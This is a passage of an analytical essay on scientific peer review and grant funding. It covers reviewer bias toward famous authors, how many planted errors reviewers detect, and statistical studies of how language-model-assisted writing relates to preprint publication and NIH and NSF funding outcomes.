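| Inoua, the novice | 65.4% | 9.9% |

If reviewers' opinions of the paper follow a bell curve, these rejection rates imply that, compared with no name, Smith's name raised the average opinion by about 0.7 standard deviations and Inoua's lowered it by about 0.4. The effect of Smith's name was more than three times that of six hours of editing.

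Adding reviewers would make the problem worse. Suppose three reviewers judge the paper independently and the majority decides. The paper then fails 13% of the time under Smith's name and 72% under Inoua's. This gap is wider than with a single reviewer because all three share the prejudice.

A laureate's past work is evidence about the next paper, so a reviewer who cannot check everything has some reason to use it. This only partly excuses the reviewers, because those who saw Smith's name were also readier to agree that the paper's information was new and that the data supported its conclusions. They could have answered both questions from the manuscript, which was the same for everyone. Experience did not help either, since reviewers with many citations of their own responded to the names in much the same way as the rest.

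The experiment used a single paper and an extreme contrast in fame. The reviewers knew their reviews would be part of a study, but not what it was testing. Smaller differences in status may matter much less. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate abstracts while varying the author's country and university, and found little effect from either. However, *The present and future of peer review* describes a clearer bias at a real computing conference, where reviewers who could see names and affiliations were more likely to recommend papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies than reviewers who could see neither.

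### What reviewers find when researchers plant errors

Experiments on prose and names show what makes reviewers like a submission. Researchers have also planted errors in submissions to test whether reviewers notice them.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a trial with 607 reviewers at the BMJ. Each received the same three papers over several months. The papers reported randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance, and the researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. On average, reviewers found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, although they spent nearly two hours on each paper. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which surveys this literature, puts the usual detection rate at between a quarter and a third.

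Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors, but the benefit did not last. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a one-day workshop, others received a package to study at home, and a control group got neither. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) report in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* that on the second paper the workshop group found an average of 2.96 major errors, the home-study group 3.14 and the control group 2.13. By the third paper, about six months later, the advantage had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for the reviewers' earlier performance. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

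The counts may understate how many errors the reviewers could have found, because someone who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. A participant in another BMJ test wrote in a letter to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted them. But stopping early cannot explain all the missed errors, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who recommended it, and they had no such reason to stop.

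Reviewers were better at rejecting bad papers than at identifying what was wrong with them. Even in the control group, about three-quarters recommended rejecting the second and third papers. That is reassuring for papers this bad, which gave a reviewer nine chances to find a serious problem, but a real submission may give only one. If each of three independent reviewers has a 29% chance of catching a given error, all three will miss it 36% of the time, rising to 73% if each has a 10% chance.

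It therefore matters which errors are easy to catch. Biased randomisation was the easiest at the BMJ. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper caught this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it. Randomisation is a standard check in a trial, and the details are usually in one passage of the methods. Reviewers were worse at catching errors about the study's context, perhaps because noticing them takes knowledge from outside the paper.

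Missing information may be the hardest fault to notice. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting sentences, and gave the papers to AI review systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted the details of the study's advance registration and the authors' statement that they had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged either as missing.

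The best system's 71% is not directly comparable to the BMJ reviewers' one-third because the papers and errors were different. Litvak also did not count false alarms among that system's 512 comments on the ten papers. Litvak tested no human reviewers, so we can only guess that people have the same trouble with omissions.

How much reviewers like a paper can also affect how many errors they find in it. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest from the European Association of Science Editors, summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. Each reviewer received one of two versions of a trial report, identical except that one reported a positive result and the other no difference. Reviewers of the positive version were more likely to recommend it, gave the same methods higher scores and found fewer errors.

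If polished prose has the same effect, an error in a polished submission would be more likely to survive review than the same error in a rough one. That would be more harmful than in the earlier model, where polish only adds points to a score. None of these experiments tested this, but a researcher could do so by planting the same errors in a rough and a polished version of one paper.

### What a language model can supply

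Fluency is the easiest of these advantages to get from a language model, and it doesn't take the six hours that Feld's editors spent on each paper. The editors also needed a guide to what economists expect in an abstract and introduction. A model doesn't need one because it was trained on enough papers and proposals to follow the conventions of most fields, including the promotional words common in grant applications.

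A language model can also make a submission look technical. Eriksson's equation had nothing to do with the abstract, so a reader with mathematical training could dismiss it. A model can write an equation that suits the topic, define every symbol and explain why the approach is standard, even if the equation serves no purpose in the project. Some readers who dismissed Eriksson's equation would probably accept that one.

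A language model cannot give an applicant a famous name or a record of finished projects. As prose becomes less informative, reviewers may rely more on these, and the way reviewers treated Inoua's manuscript suggests that newcomers would suffer. Huber and colleagues recommend hiding authors' names, which removes that danger but makes reviewers depend more on the text, the part of a submission that a model can change most easily. Hiding names is also a problem for grant panels because they have to judge whether a team can carry out its plan.

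Language models can also remove the faults that reviewers are best at catching. An applicant with a poor grasp of randomisation can ask a model for a paragraph on it and get a correct one. In a proposal, that paragraph describes work the team has yet to do. If the team understands and follows it, the research will be better. If not, the panel has lost one of the few warning signs it could be expected to notice, and the remaining weaknesses are more likely to be ones that reviewers usually miss.

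## Preprints after ChatGPT: complex writing stops marking good papers

Experiments on editing and author names can change a submission while keeping the research the same. Seeing what happened across whole fields once authors had language models requires comparing real papers. In the largest comparison, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online without waiting for peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million came from arXiv (mathematics, physics, computer science and neighbouring fields), 221,000 from bioRxiv (biology) and 676,000 from SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The researchers also used 28,000 reviews of 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, the conference's first edition after ChatGPT's release.

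Complex writing correlated with success in peer review among papers that showed no sign of a language model, but with failure among papers that did. Kusumegi and colleagues' data support a narrower conclusion than the one they draw, which is that complex machine-written language "often disguises weak scientific contributions". Their wording makes it sound as if reviewers are being fooled.

### Estimating how much a model wrote

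Few authors disclose their use of a model, so the researchers estimated each abstract's *LLM involvement*, the share of its sentences that a language model wrote or altered. They adapted Weixin Liang and colleagues' method, which others have since applied to grant proposals.

For each archive, they took 2,000 abstracts a month from January to October 2022, before ChatGPT, and counted how often each word appeared. They then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the same abstracts and counted again. Since the topics had not changed, the differences mostly reflected the model's habits.

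Suppose a word appears in 2% of the human sentences and 10% of the rewritten ones. If it appears in 4% of the sentences in a new batch of papers, and α is the share that a model wrote, then

0.02 × (1 − α) + 0.10 × α = 0.04

and α is 0.25. One word is far too little evidence for a single abstract, so the method uses the whole vocabulary. For each sentence x, it calculates P(x), the probability of that combination of present and absent words in human writing, and Q(x), the same probability in the model's writing. The estimate of α is the value between 0 and 1 that maximises

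Σ log[(1 − α) × P(x) + α × Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all the sentences in the abstract.

Kusumegi and colleagues counted a preprint as assisted if α was above 0.1, and an ICLR paper if it was above 0.15. The lower threshold is easy to exceed, since it amounts to less than one sentence of model-like text in an eight-sentence abstract. They chose it because abstracts above about 0.1 became more common after 2022 and those below it became rarer.

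Their estimates correlated at 0.64 with those of GPTZero, a commercial detector, on a sample of arXiv papers. Estimates from abstracts and introductions also correlated fairly well, at 0.59 on arXiv and 0.45 on bioRxiv, although the introductions showed less LLM involvement. A paper would still count as unassisted if its authors used a model only in the methods section, or edited the model's text until its characteristic patterns disappeared.

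The method also goes out of date, because it looks for the writing habits of one model. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, 2026) tracked word use in 638,937 preprint abstracts up to April 2026. "Delve", which ChatGPT was known for overusing, rose sharply after 2022 and then declined, while "across" and "align" kept rising. A detector built on the vocabulary of 2023 would need regular retraining.

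### What the complexity score measures

The study's measure of complexity is the Flesch Reading Ease score, a readability formula from 1948, with its sign reversed:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

An abstract with 22 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about −15. The score depends mostly on word length. Adding a tenth of a syllable to the average word raises it by 8.5 points, about as much as adding eight words to every sentence.

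Complexity is quite different from good prose. The editors in Feld's experiment followed a guide that recommended familiar words, so they may well have lowered the complexity of the papers they improved. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to measure *bad* writing. They studied 6,957 submissions to the management journal Organization Science and found that reading ease was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than five years earlier. They attribute nearly all of the decline to heavily AI-generated text and conclude that AI has worsened the writing in the journal's submissions.

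Neither team asked readers to judge the prose, but Miletić and Falk (2026) did in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, a small pilot study with 20 experts in language technology. Passages that a language model had "improved" had longer words and a less varied vocabulary, but the experts generally rated them as more understandable and more exciting than the originals. The formula would have scored these passages as harder to read. It seems safest to treat the score as a measure of long words, which some readers associate with expertise and which language models tend to use.

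Long words have become more common. Hubarava and Ineichen found that the reading ease of abstracts began to fall faster after November 2022 in all four collections they studied: AI, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine. Longer words accounted for between 54% (medicine) and 94% (quantitative biology) of the change in a related readability score. The researchers caution that other changes, such as better machine translation, may have contributed.

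### Did authors produce more papers?

Kusumegi and colleagues also compared authors' output before and after their first assisted preprint with the output of authors who had no such preprint. They estimated that monthly output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. Serious problems with these estimates have since emerged.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, object to how the study dates adoption. The study assumes that an author adopted a language model in the first month the detector flags one of their papers. The months before that therefore contain no flagged papers, which makes them more likely to be months in which the author posted little. Later months can contain any number of flagged papers, so output appears to rise even if nothing has changed.

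This illusion can be large. Suppose authors post papers at random times and the detector flags 30% of them, also at random. In the month before the first flag, average output will be 70% of the authors' true average. The return to normal afterwards will look like a 43% increase.

Renault and colleagues rebuilt the arXiv analysis and got an average effect of 0.36 on the regression's logarithmic scale. They then replaced the detector with rules that could not identify LLM use. Flagging papers at random gave 0.30, and flagging abstracts that contained "data", "paper" or "find" gave 0.37. The detector gave 0.11 even on papers from before ChatGPT. RITM, Renault's research centre, reports that the critique has since appeared in PNAS.

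The two teams explain one of the original study's checks differently. When Kusumegi and colleagues raised the detection threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, the estimated gain on arXiv fell from 0.362 to 0.201. They suggested that a strict threshold misses early, light use and so dates adoption too late. Renault and colleagues reply that a strict threshold flags fewer papers and so shrinks the illusion. Renault and colleagues' explanation is hard to dismiss because flagging papers at random reproduces most of the effect.

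The objection also applies to the finding that non-native English speakers gained most. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions had an estimated gain of about 89% on bioRxiv and SSRN, roughly twice that of authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. But if the detector flags one group's papers more often, that group will show a larger illusory gain.

Language models may still have raised output, as Renault and colleagues accept. Organization Science received 42% more submissions in 2024 and 2025 than in the previous two years, and this count does not depend on when any author adopted a model. Gartenberg and colleagues found that submissions with little or no AI writing declined, while the rest grew by a larger number. Some of that growth probably came from authors who would have submitted anyway and had started writing with AI.

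### How strong is the reversal?

This criticism does not apply to the result about complexity, which does not use adoption dates. For preprints posted since 2023, Kusumegi and colleagues checked whether each had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. They estimated how the odds of publication changed with complexity, with and without controls for the field and month of posting. The table converts their coefficients into the effect of 20 extra points of complexity, or about a quarter of a syllable per word. The figures are approximate because the published coefficients have only three decimal places.

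| Archive | Unassisted, no controls | Assisted, no controls | Unassisted, with controls | Assisted, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | +8% | −16% | +4% | −4% |
| bioRxiv | +4% | −8% | +4% | −4% |
| SSRN | +17% | −10% | +13% | −6% |

The relationship between complex writing and publication reverses in every archive, but complexity was a weak signal to begin with. For an arXiv paper with a 45% chance of publication, a 16% fall in the odds reduces the chance to about 41%, and a 4% fall reduces it to 44%.

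On arXiv, most of the reversal disappears with the controls. Timing may be one reason, because an abstract posted in May 2024 had almost no chance of reaching a journal by June. If later papers were also more likely to contain complex machine-written text, complexity would appear to reduce the chance of publication. With controls, the difference between assisted and unassisted papers remains statistically significant in all three archives. The negative slope for assisted papers is less certain and, judging by the rounded standard errors, could be zero on bioRxiv and SSRN. There is therefore stronger evidence that complexity stopped being a good sign in assisted papers than that it became a bad one.

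The timing problem doesn't affect the ICLR data, because reviewers scored all the submissions in the same round. On a scale from 1 to 10, 20 extra points of complexity were associated with a rating 0.10 higher for unassisted papers and 0.06 lower for assisted ones. Assisted papers scored the same as unassisted ones when their abstracts were fairly plain, at a complexity of about −30, but 0.24 lower at a complexity of 0.

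Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal for word length alone, for clauses built on "-ing" verbs and for promotional words, but only a weak one for sentence length. GPT-3.5 used long words, "-ing" clauses and promotional words heavily. On arXiv, for example, promotional words made up 1.64% of assisted abstracts and 0.97% of the others.

This suggests another explanation for the reversal. The regressions classify each paper only as assisted or unassisted, but a model may have changed one sentence in one assisted abstract and written all of another. Among assisted papers, higher complexity may therefore partly indicate that the model wrote more of the text. If authors with weaker papers relied on the model more, complexity would correlate with rejection even if reviewers ignored it. Comparing papers with the same estimated LLM involvement would help to test this.

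### Were the reviewers fooled?

Among papers written with language model assistance, those with complex prose did worse in review than those with plain prose. On average, then, complex prose did not fool reviewers, either because they recognized that it did not indicate quality or because they disliked it.

But the study cannot show that reviewers judged these papers correctly either, because it measures quality by the reviewers' own verdicts. Publication means that reviewers and editors approved a paper, and an ICLR rating is a reviewer's opinion. If all the reviewers mistook a weak paper for a good one, the study would count it as good.

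An invented example shows how much this can hide.

| | Before language models | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strong papers submitted | 50 | 20 |
| Strong papers accepted | 30 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Weak papers submitted | 50 | 80 |
| Weak papers accepted | 10 (20%) | 20 (25%) |
| Total accepted, out of 100 | 40 | 32 |
| Share of accepted papers that are weak | 25% | 63% |

In this example, reviewers mistake polished weak papers for good ones more often than before, and most of the papers they accept are now weak. The acceptance rate still falls because they receive so many more weak papers. Someone who saw only the acceptance rates might conclude that reviewers had become harder to impress.

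Other studies of real submissions also find that assisted papers do badly. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, applied the same detection method to the full text of papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and 2025. Reviewers who showed no sign of using a model gave assisted papers an average score of 4.15, compared with 5.12 for other papers. They also gave assisted papers lower marks for soundness, contribution and even presentation, which a writing tool might be expected to improve. Gartenberg and colleagues report that Organization Science rejected nearly all AI-driven writing. The journal's *More Versus Better, Part III* adds that editors turned down most such papers without sending them for review.

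Sharma and colleagues tested whether reviewers were reacting to the research or the style. They set aside one human review of each paper and used its rating as a measure of quality. Among papers that this reviewer rated 3 or lower, the other human reviewers scored assisted papers about one point below the rest. Among those rated 8 or higher, the scores barely differed. A general dislike of machine-written prose should have lowered the strong papers' scores too, so this points towards weak research as the cause. However, only 29 papers in the top group were assisted, and the measure of quality is itself a reviewer's opinion. If two reviewers dislike machine-written prose, one will put the paper in the low group and the other will penalise it there.

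Experiments that keep the research constant make it less likely that assisted papers do badly simply because reviewers dislike machine text. In Feld's experiment, economists preferred edited papers. In Miletić and Falk's, experts preferred passages that a model had revised, although they also expressed negative attitudes towards language models. Assisted papers therefore probably do badly because weaker papers are more likely to contain obvious machine text. The weakness may come from who chooses to use models this way, or from researchers rushing their work because writing had become easy.

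The papers most likely to fool reviewers may be among those the study counts as unassisted, because an author who uses a model skilfully and removes the words it overuses will usually pass the detector. In that group, complex writing is still associated with success. Kusumegi and colleagues' findings therefore apply mainly to visible LLM use, and to the models of 2023 and early 2024, which left more obvious traces than an author would need to leave today.

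Language models also increasingly influence reviewers' verdicts. Sharma and colleagues found substantial signs of model-written text in 26.65% of ICLR 2025 reviews. When the same paper received reviews written with and without a model's help, the assisted reviews rated it higher, by an average of 0.24 points for unassisted papers and 0.34 for assisted ones. A study that uses publication to measure quality will therefore increasingly also measure how reviewers' models rate papers.

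Invented references could help measure quality without relying on reviewers' opinions. According to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), Mathijs de Vaan, one of Kusumegi's co-authors, is now studying them. They would reveal careless work, but a paper with accurate references can still report worthless research.

### Falling back on reputation

Kusumegi and colleagues are concerned that reviewers may judge papers by their authors' pedigree and institutions once the writing no longer helps them, a concern also raised by the experiment with Vernon Smith's name. Doing so would counteract the help that language models give second-language writers.

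*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) gives a formal model of how this could happen. Each author has a reputation ρ, the probability that their paper is correct. A reader can ignore the paper, use it without checking, or check it first at a cost c. Using a correct paper brings a benefit V, and using a wrong one does damage D. Checking is better than ignoring when ρ × V exceeds c, and better than using the paper without checking when (1 − ρ) × D exceeds c. Readers therefore check papers by authors whose reputations lie between c/V and 1 − c/D.

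If V = 1, D = 2 and the checking cost is 0.2, readers ignore authors with reputations below 0.2, trust those above 0.9 and check everyone in between. As writing gets easier, more papers compete for the same amount of attention, and the effective checking cost rises. At 0.5, readers check only authors with reputations between 0.5 and 0.75. At two-thirds, they check nobody, and whether they trust or ignore a paper depends entirely on its author's reputation.

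In Kuhle's model, readers learn nothing from a paper until they check it, so they turn to authors' names more quickly than real readers would. ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, so reputation is unlikely to explain the low scores there. There is not yet direct evidence that reviewers elsewhere rely more on pedigree than they used to. But newcomers do not seem to be benefiting from language models at Organization Science. Gartenberg and colleagues found that new entrants and teams from non-English-speaking countries were the most likely to write with AI there and gained no advantage in review.

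In Kuhle's model, if AI reduces the attention needed to check a paper by more than it reduces the effort needed to write one, readers start checking famous authors' papers again and reading those by unknown authors.

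## NIH and NSF proposals: machine-assisted text and funding decisions

Grant proposals are harder to study than preprints because funders keep the unsuccessful ones confidential. For *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained about 4,100 proposals to NIH and 1,600 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most fields outside medicine, from two large US research universities. The proposals had start dates from 2021 to 2025, and some were still awaiting a decision. They also analysed the public abstracts of about 131,000 awards that the two agencies made nationwide.

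At NIH, proposals with more signs of machine-written text were more likely to win funding. The resulting awards produced more papers, but not detectably more highly cited ones. Neither the higher funding rate nor the higher paper count was found at NSF. At both agencies, proposals with more signs of machine-written text were more similar to what the agency had recently funded.

The team posted a preprint in January 2026, and the journal PNAS published the study in August. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026), an article from the researchers' business school, gives the main figures from the published version. They match those in the preprint, which has more detailed tables.

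### Comparing researchers with themselves

Qian and colleagues estimated LLM involvement from each abstract's vocabulary, much as Kusumegi and colleagues did for preprints. LLM involvement rose sharply from 2023, and the abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no machine text and one with about 10 to 15%. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists who use AI propose less distinctive ideas for federal research grants* that these patterns held when the team used Claude, Gemini and Llama.

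A simple comparison of assisted and unassisted proposals would mislead if different kinds of researchers wrote them. The team therefore used the regression

outcome = β × LLM involvement + δ × log(funding) + year + field + investigator

where the last three terms adjust for the average outcome in each year, in each field and for each investigator. The investigator term removes anything about a person that stays the same, such as ability or reputation. What remains is whether the same person's proposals do better when they contain more machine text.

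Comparing success rates without accounting for who wrote each proposal can hide the effect of assistance. Suppose researcher A wins funding for 30% of unassisted proposals and 34% of assisted ones, while researcher B wins 20% and 24%. If A wrote 70% of the unassisted proposals and B wrote 70% of the assisted ones, both groups of proposals succeed 27% of the time. Assistance appears to make no difference, although each researcher's success rate is 4 percentage points higher with it.

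The method cannot adjust for differences between one person's proposals. If researchers use a language model mainly on their best ideas, or mainly on their most routine ones, the regression's estimate of the language model's effect will include the effect of differences between the ideas.

### Closer to what the agency already funds

*Semantic distinctiveness* measures how much a proposal's subject differs from work the agency recently funded. Qian and colleagues used SPECTER2, a model that converts a scientific text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 0 when the lists point in the same direction. The researchers averaged each abstract's distance from everything the same agency had funded the year before, then ranked the averages from 0 to 100 within each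 agency and year.

A high rank means that a proposal's subject is unusual for the agency, not that the proposal is original. Suppose an agency has funded 90 projects on cancer and 10 on fungi. The distance between two projects is 0.1 if they share a subject and 0.5 if they don't. An original cancer proposal would then have an average distance of 0.14 from the funded projects, while a proposal that repeats an old fungus project would average 0.46 and rank as far more distinctive.

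Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of LLM involvement lowered the distinctiveness rank by about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and 4 for NIH awards. The confidential proposals showed the same tendency. This is a small change for a single project, like dropping from the 50th percentile to the 45th or 46th, but it could matter if thousands of applicants shift in the same direction.

The change seems to go beyond wording. Northwestern Innovation Institute's *AI is changing who wins research grants* describes a test in which researchers had a model rewrite existing abstracts without changing the scientific content. The abstracts' positions barely moved, and the institute, where the researchers work, concludes that the ideas themselves are converging.

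That conclusion requires evidence that models changed researchers' ideas, which the test doesn't provide. Researchers might use a model for routine proposals and write unusual ones by hand, perhaps because models are less helpful with unfamiliar material. Assisted proposals would then be less distinctive even if models had no effect on what researchers proposed.

### The funding advantage at NIH

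An increase from the 25th to the 75th percentile of LLM involvement was associated with about a 4-percentage-point higher chance of NIH funding. The regression coefficient is 0.19, so the two percentiles must be about 0.21 apart, roughly the difference between an abstract with almost no machine text and one in which a model wrote or altered a fifth of the sentences.

A four-point advantage is substantial. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports a 21.3% success rate for NIH applications from research-intensive universities. If scores follow a bell curve, they would have to improve by about 0.13 standard deviations to raise that rate to 25.3%, which is two-thirds of the effect of professional editing in Feld's experiment. The same improvement would raise a 13% chance of funding to 16%. Small advantages matter more as funding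 tightens. DrugMonkey reports that the percentile score at which NIH funded virtually every application fell from about 9 to 4 in fiscal 2025.

However, this estimate is less secure than it looks, because without the investigator adjustment the advantage shrinks to about 1 point and could easily be zero. One possible reason is that researchers who use models heavily are less successful in general, as in the example of A and B. This would fit the evidence from ICLR and Organization Science that weaker papers contain more visible machine text. But the adjusted result depends entirely on comparing a few proposals by each researcher, so researchers with only one proposal contribute nothing to it.

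The published margin of error may also be too narrow. The analysis began with 1,783 NIH proposals that had a decision, but the version with investigator adjustments has 5,632 observations. The researchers apparently entered each proposal once for every combination of its fields and named investigators. If so, one successful proposal from a large team counts as several successes. The researchers allowed for similarities among each investigator's proposals, but this does not fully correct for counting the same decision under several names.

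The contrast with NSF is also uncertain. The NSF estimate is close to zero, but it comes from only 816 decided proposals. Its 95% confidence interval for the same increase in LLM involvement runs from about 3 points worse to 4 points better, so the advantage at NSF could be as large as at NIH. A rough test of the difference between the agencies gives a p-value of about 0.11, which is weak evidence that they differ.

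If NIH and NSF do differ, the subjects they fund don't fully explain why. Kellogg Insight reports that the team found the same contrast in biomedical research alone, the largest field that both agencies fund. Qian suggests that NIH's preference for strong preliminary results may contribute.

The preference for assisted proposals presumably comes from human reviewers, since NIH (2026) prohibits them from using generative AI to write their critiques. NIH does allow applicants limited help from AI, but it does not accept applications "substantially developed by AI" as original work, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). This gives applicants a reason to remove the traces that the detector looks for.

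### More papers, and an unclear result for the best ones

Among NIH awards that started in 2023 and 2024, the same increase in LLM involvement was associated with about 5% more papers. The evidence of a difference from NSF is stronger here, since the NSF estimate was slightly negative and close to zero. But the NIH result again depends on adjusting for the investigator. When the team adjusted only for award size, awards with more machine text produced fewer papers. After it also adjusted for year and field, they produced about the same number.

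Qian and colleagues found no statistically significant increase in papers among the 5% most cited in their field and year. They describe the extra output as concentrated in less-cited papers, but the data are also consistent with an increase in highly cited ones. As a rough comparison, larger NIH awards in the same regressions produced more papers and more highly cited papers, and the coefficient for highly cited papers was about 0.4 times the coefficient for all papers. If the ratio were the same for machine text, its coefficient for highly cited papers would be about 0.11. The estimate was 0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14, which includes 0.11.

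The comparison supports the researchers better for the top 1% of most cited papers. If assisted awards had produced more of these papers in proportion to their extra output, the coefficient would be about 0.04. The estimate was −0.02 and its interval ends at 0.03, so a proportional increase probably did not occur.

This evidence is early, since the team counted papers and citations only up to November 2025, less than three years after the first of these awards began. Many papers from the first year of a grant report work already under way when the applicant wrote the proposal. A high early count may therefore reflect how ready a project was to start rather than how much the grant achieved.

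Faster writing may also explain the additional papers. A researcher who uses a language model to write a proposal may also use one to write papers, and could then publish the same results sooner or divide them among more articles. Qian and colleagues suggest that models may mainly speed up communication, while experiments and data collection take as long as before.

### Promotional words

Grant applicants were using increasingly promotional language long before ChatGPT. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* (Millar, Batalo and Budgell, 2022) examined 901,717 abstracts of NIH projects from 1985 to 2020 and found that 130 promotional adjectives had become more common. Other researchers have used a list of 139 words from this work, including "groundbreaking", "unique" and "transformative", to test whether such language correlates with success.

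Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, counted promotional words in the full texts of 2,649 NIH proposals, 561 NSF proposals and 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. About one word in a hundred was promotional. Proposals with more of these words were more likely to be funded, after adjustment for the applicants' publications, citations and previous grants. Length and readability had little or no relationship with success.

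In a related analysis of biomedical proposals, Qiu and colleagues found that one extra percentage point of promotional words, which would double the usual amount, raised the odds of NIH funding by 51%. A more typical difference between proposals, 0.4 points, would raise a 21.3% chance of funding to about 24%. That increase is close to the advantage Qian and colleagues found for machine text.

Before adjustment, promotional words made up 0.93% of successful NIH proposals and 0.89% of unsuccessful ones, a difference of about three words in an application of average length. Three words are unlikely to have decided many cases, so promotional language may mostly indicate something else, such as an applicant's confidence or help from an experienced grant writer.

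Before language models, promotional words in proposals seemed to carry some information about the research. Peng and colleagues measured the novelty of proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation by whether they cited unusual combinations of journals. Proposals with more promotional words were more novel by this measure, and the funded ones led to more papers in journals with higher citation rates. But novelty did not predict funding, so it can't easily explain why promotional proposals won. Publication in those journals also depends on editors and reviewers, who may like confident writing as much as grant panels do.

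Peng and colleagues also replaced promotional words with neutral ones and used an algorithm to measure how positive the text was. When they replaced all of the promotional words, at least 88% of the NIH and NSF proposals became less positive. Replacing words like "outstanding" is almost certain to have this effect, and it does not show that reviewers would have given the proposals lower scores.

Language models also use this vocabulary heavily, as Kusumegi's arXiv data showed. If promotional language used to accompany novelty, models may be breaking that link, since Qian and colleagues found that assisted proposals were less distinctive. This is a guess, because their measure differs from Peng's, but it would be similar to what happened with complex writing in preprints.

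Qian and colleagues checked whether their detector was merely counting promotional words. They removed all 139 such words from the original and machine-rewritten abstracts, then estimated LLM involvement again. The new estimates correlated with the old ones at 0.95 to 0.97, so the detector responds to much more than promotional words.

Removing promotional words from the detector's vocabulary doesn't test whether hype helps assisted proposals get funded. Even if models added promotional words and reviewers rewarded only those words, the estimated LLM involvement would barely change after the removal and would still predict funding. To test the explanation, the researchers would need to add the share of promotional words to the funding regression and see whether the effect of LLM involvement shrank.

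### Four explanations for the NIH result

Reviewers may reward polish or projects that resemble past awards. Applicants may also use models more on their stronger proposals, or a model may help reviewers see the merits of a good plan. These explanations predict different results for funded projects.

| Explanation | Papers from assisted awards | Highly cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers reward polish | slightly fewer | slightly fewer |
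| Reviewers reward closeness to past awards | more, especially early on | no more, perhaps fewer |
| Applicants use models on stronger proposals | more | more |
| Models make good plans clearer | more | more |
| *Found at NIH* | *about 5% more* | *no detectable increase* |

If polish alone explained the funding advantage, some weaker projects would win funding, and assisted awards should do worse on average. Assisted awards instead produced more papers, which counts against the idea that reviewers are funding large numbers of empty proposals. But if polish raises scores by 0.13 standard deviations and scores have a correlation of 0.6 with quality, as in one row of the earlier model, the average quality of funded assisted projects would fall by only about 0.06 standard deviations. A slight increase in writing speed could easily hide a loss of that size in a count of papers.

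The third explanation is hard to rule out because it requires no mistake by reviewers and no benefit from the model. An investigator revising an unsuccessful NIH application may use a model to address the reviewers' criticisms. The new version would contain more machine text and be a better proposal. The regression adjusts for the general rise in LLM use over time, but not for whether a proposal was a revision. If revised proposals were better in every respect, they should eventually produce more highly cited papers as well.

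Clearer explanations should mainly help strong plans. The extra papers fit this, but it doesn't explain why proposals would become less distinctive. The prose may not be clearer, either. Qian and colleagues found that abstracts with more machine text had longer words and sentences, as measured by the Flesch formula, although Miletić and Falk's experts found passages easier to understand after a model had revised them.

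Similarity to past awards is the explanation that best fits the results. A project that uses established methods on a familiar subject should produce papers quickly, but few that change its field. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian suggests that NIH reviewers may favour "incremental, executable projects" and that models help applicants match this template, but says the team can only speculate about the reason.

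The drop in distinctiveness looks too small for closeness to explain the whole funding advantage. Among the confidential NIH proposals, the increase in LLM involvement that went with a 4-percentage-point funding advantage lowered the distinctiveness rank by about 5 points. For closeness to explain all of that advantage, each point of rank would have to change the chance of funding by 0.8 percentage points. The most and least distinctive proposals would then differ by about 80 percentage points in their chance of funding, which is impossible with an average success rate near 21% if the relationship is roughly linear. If the real difference were 20 percentage points, closeness would explain only 1 of the 4.

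A rank based on abstracts is a crude measure, so closeness could matter more than this suggests. Two proposals on the same subject can differ greatly in how cautious their plans are or how much preliminary data they contain. Still, the advantage probably has more than one cause. Qian and colleagues could learn more by adding both distinctiveness and promotional words to the funding regression.

### Conformity without deception

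Rewarding polish requires a reviewer to misjudge the proposal, but a panel can reward conformity while understanding a conventional project well, because it funds the project on the grounds that it will probably work. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) compares two projects on AI news systems. One studies a widely used English-language system and already has data and preliminary results. The other studies a language with few speakers, and its team might spend the first year just making the research possible. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible, but if panels always do so, the smaller language will never get the data it needs to compete.

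The fault is in the overall choice of projects rather than in any one score. Teaching reviewers to discount fluent prose would not fix it, because they have judged each project's chances correctly. A funder would have to give more weight to uncertain projects or set money aside for them.

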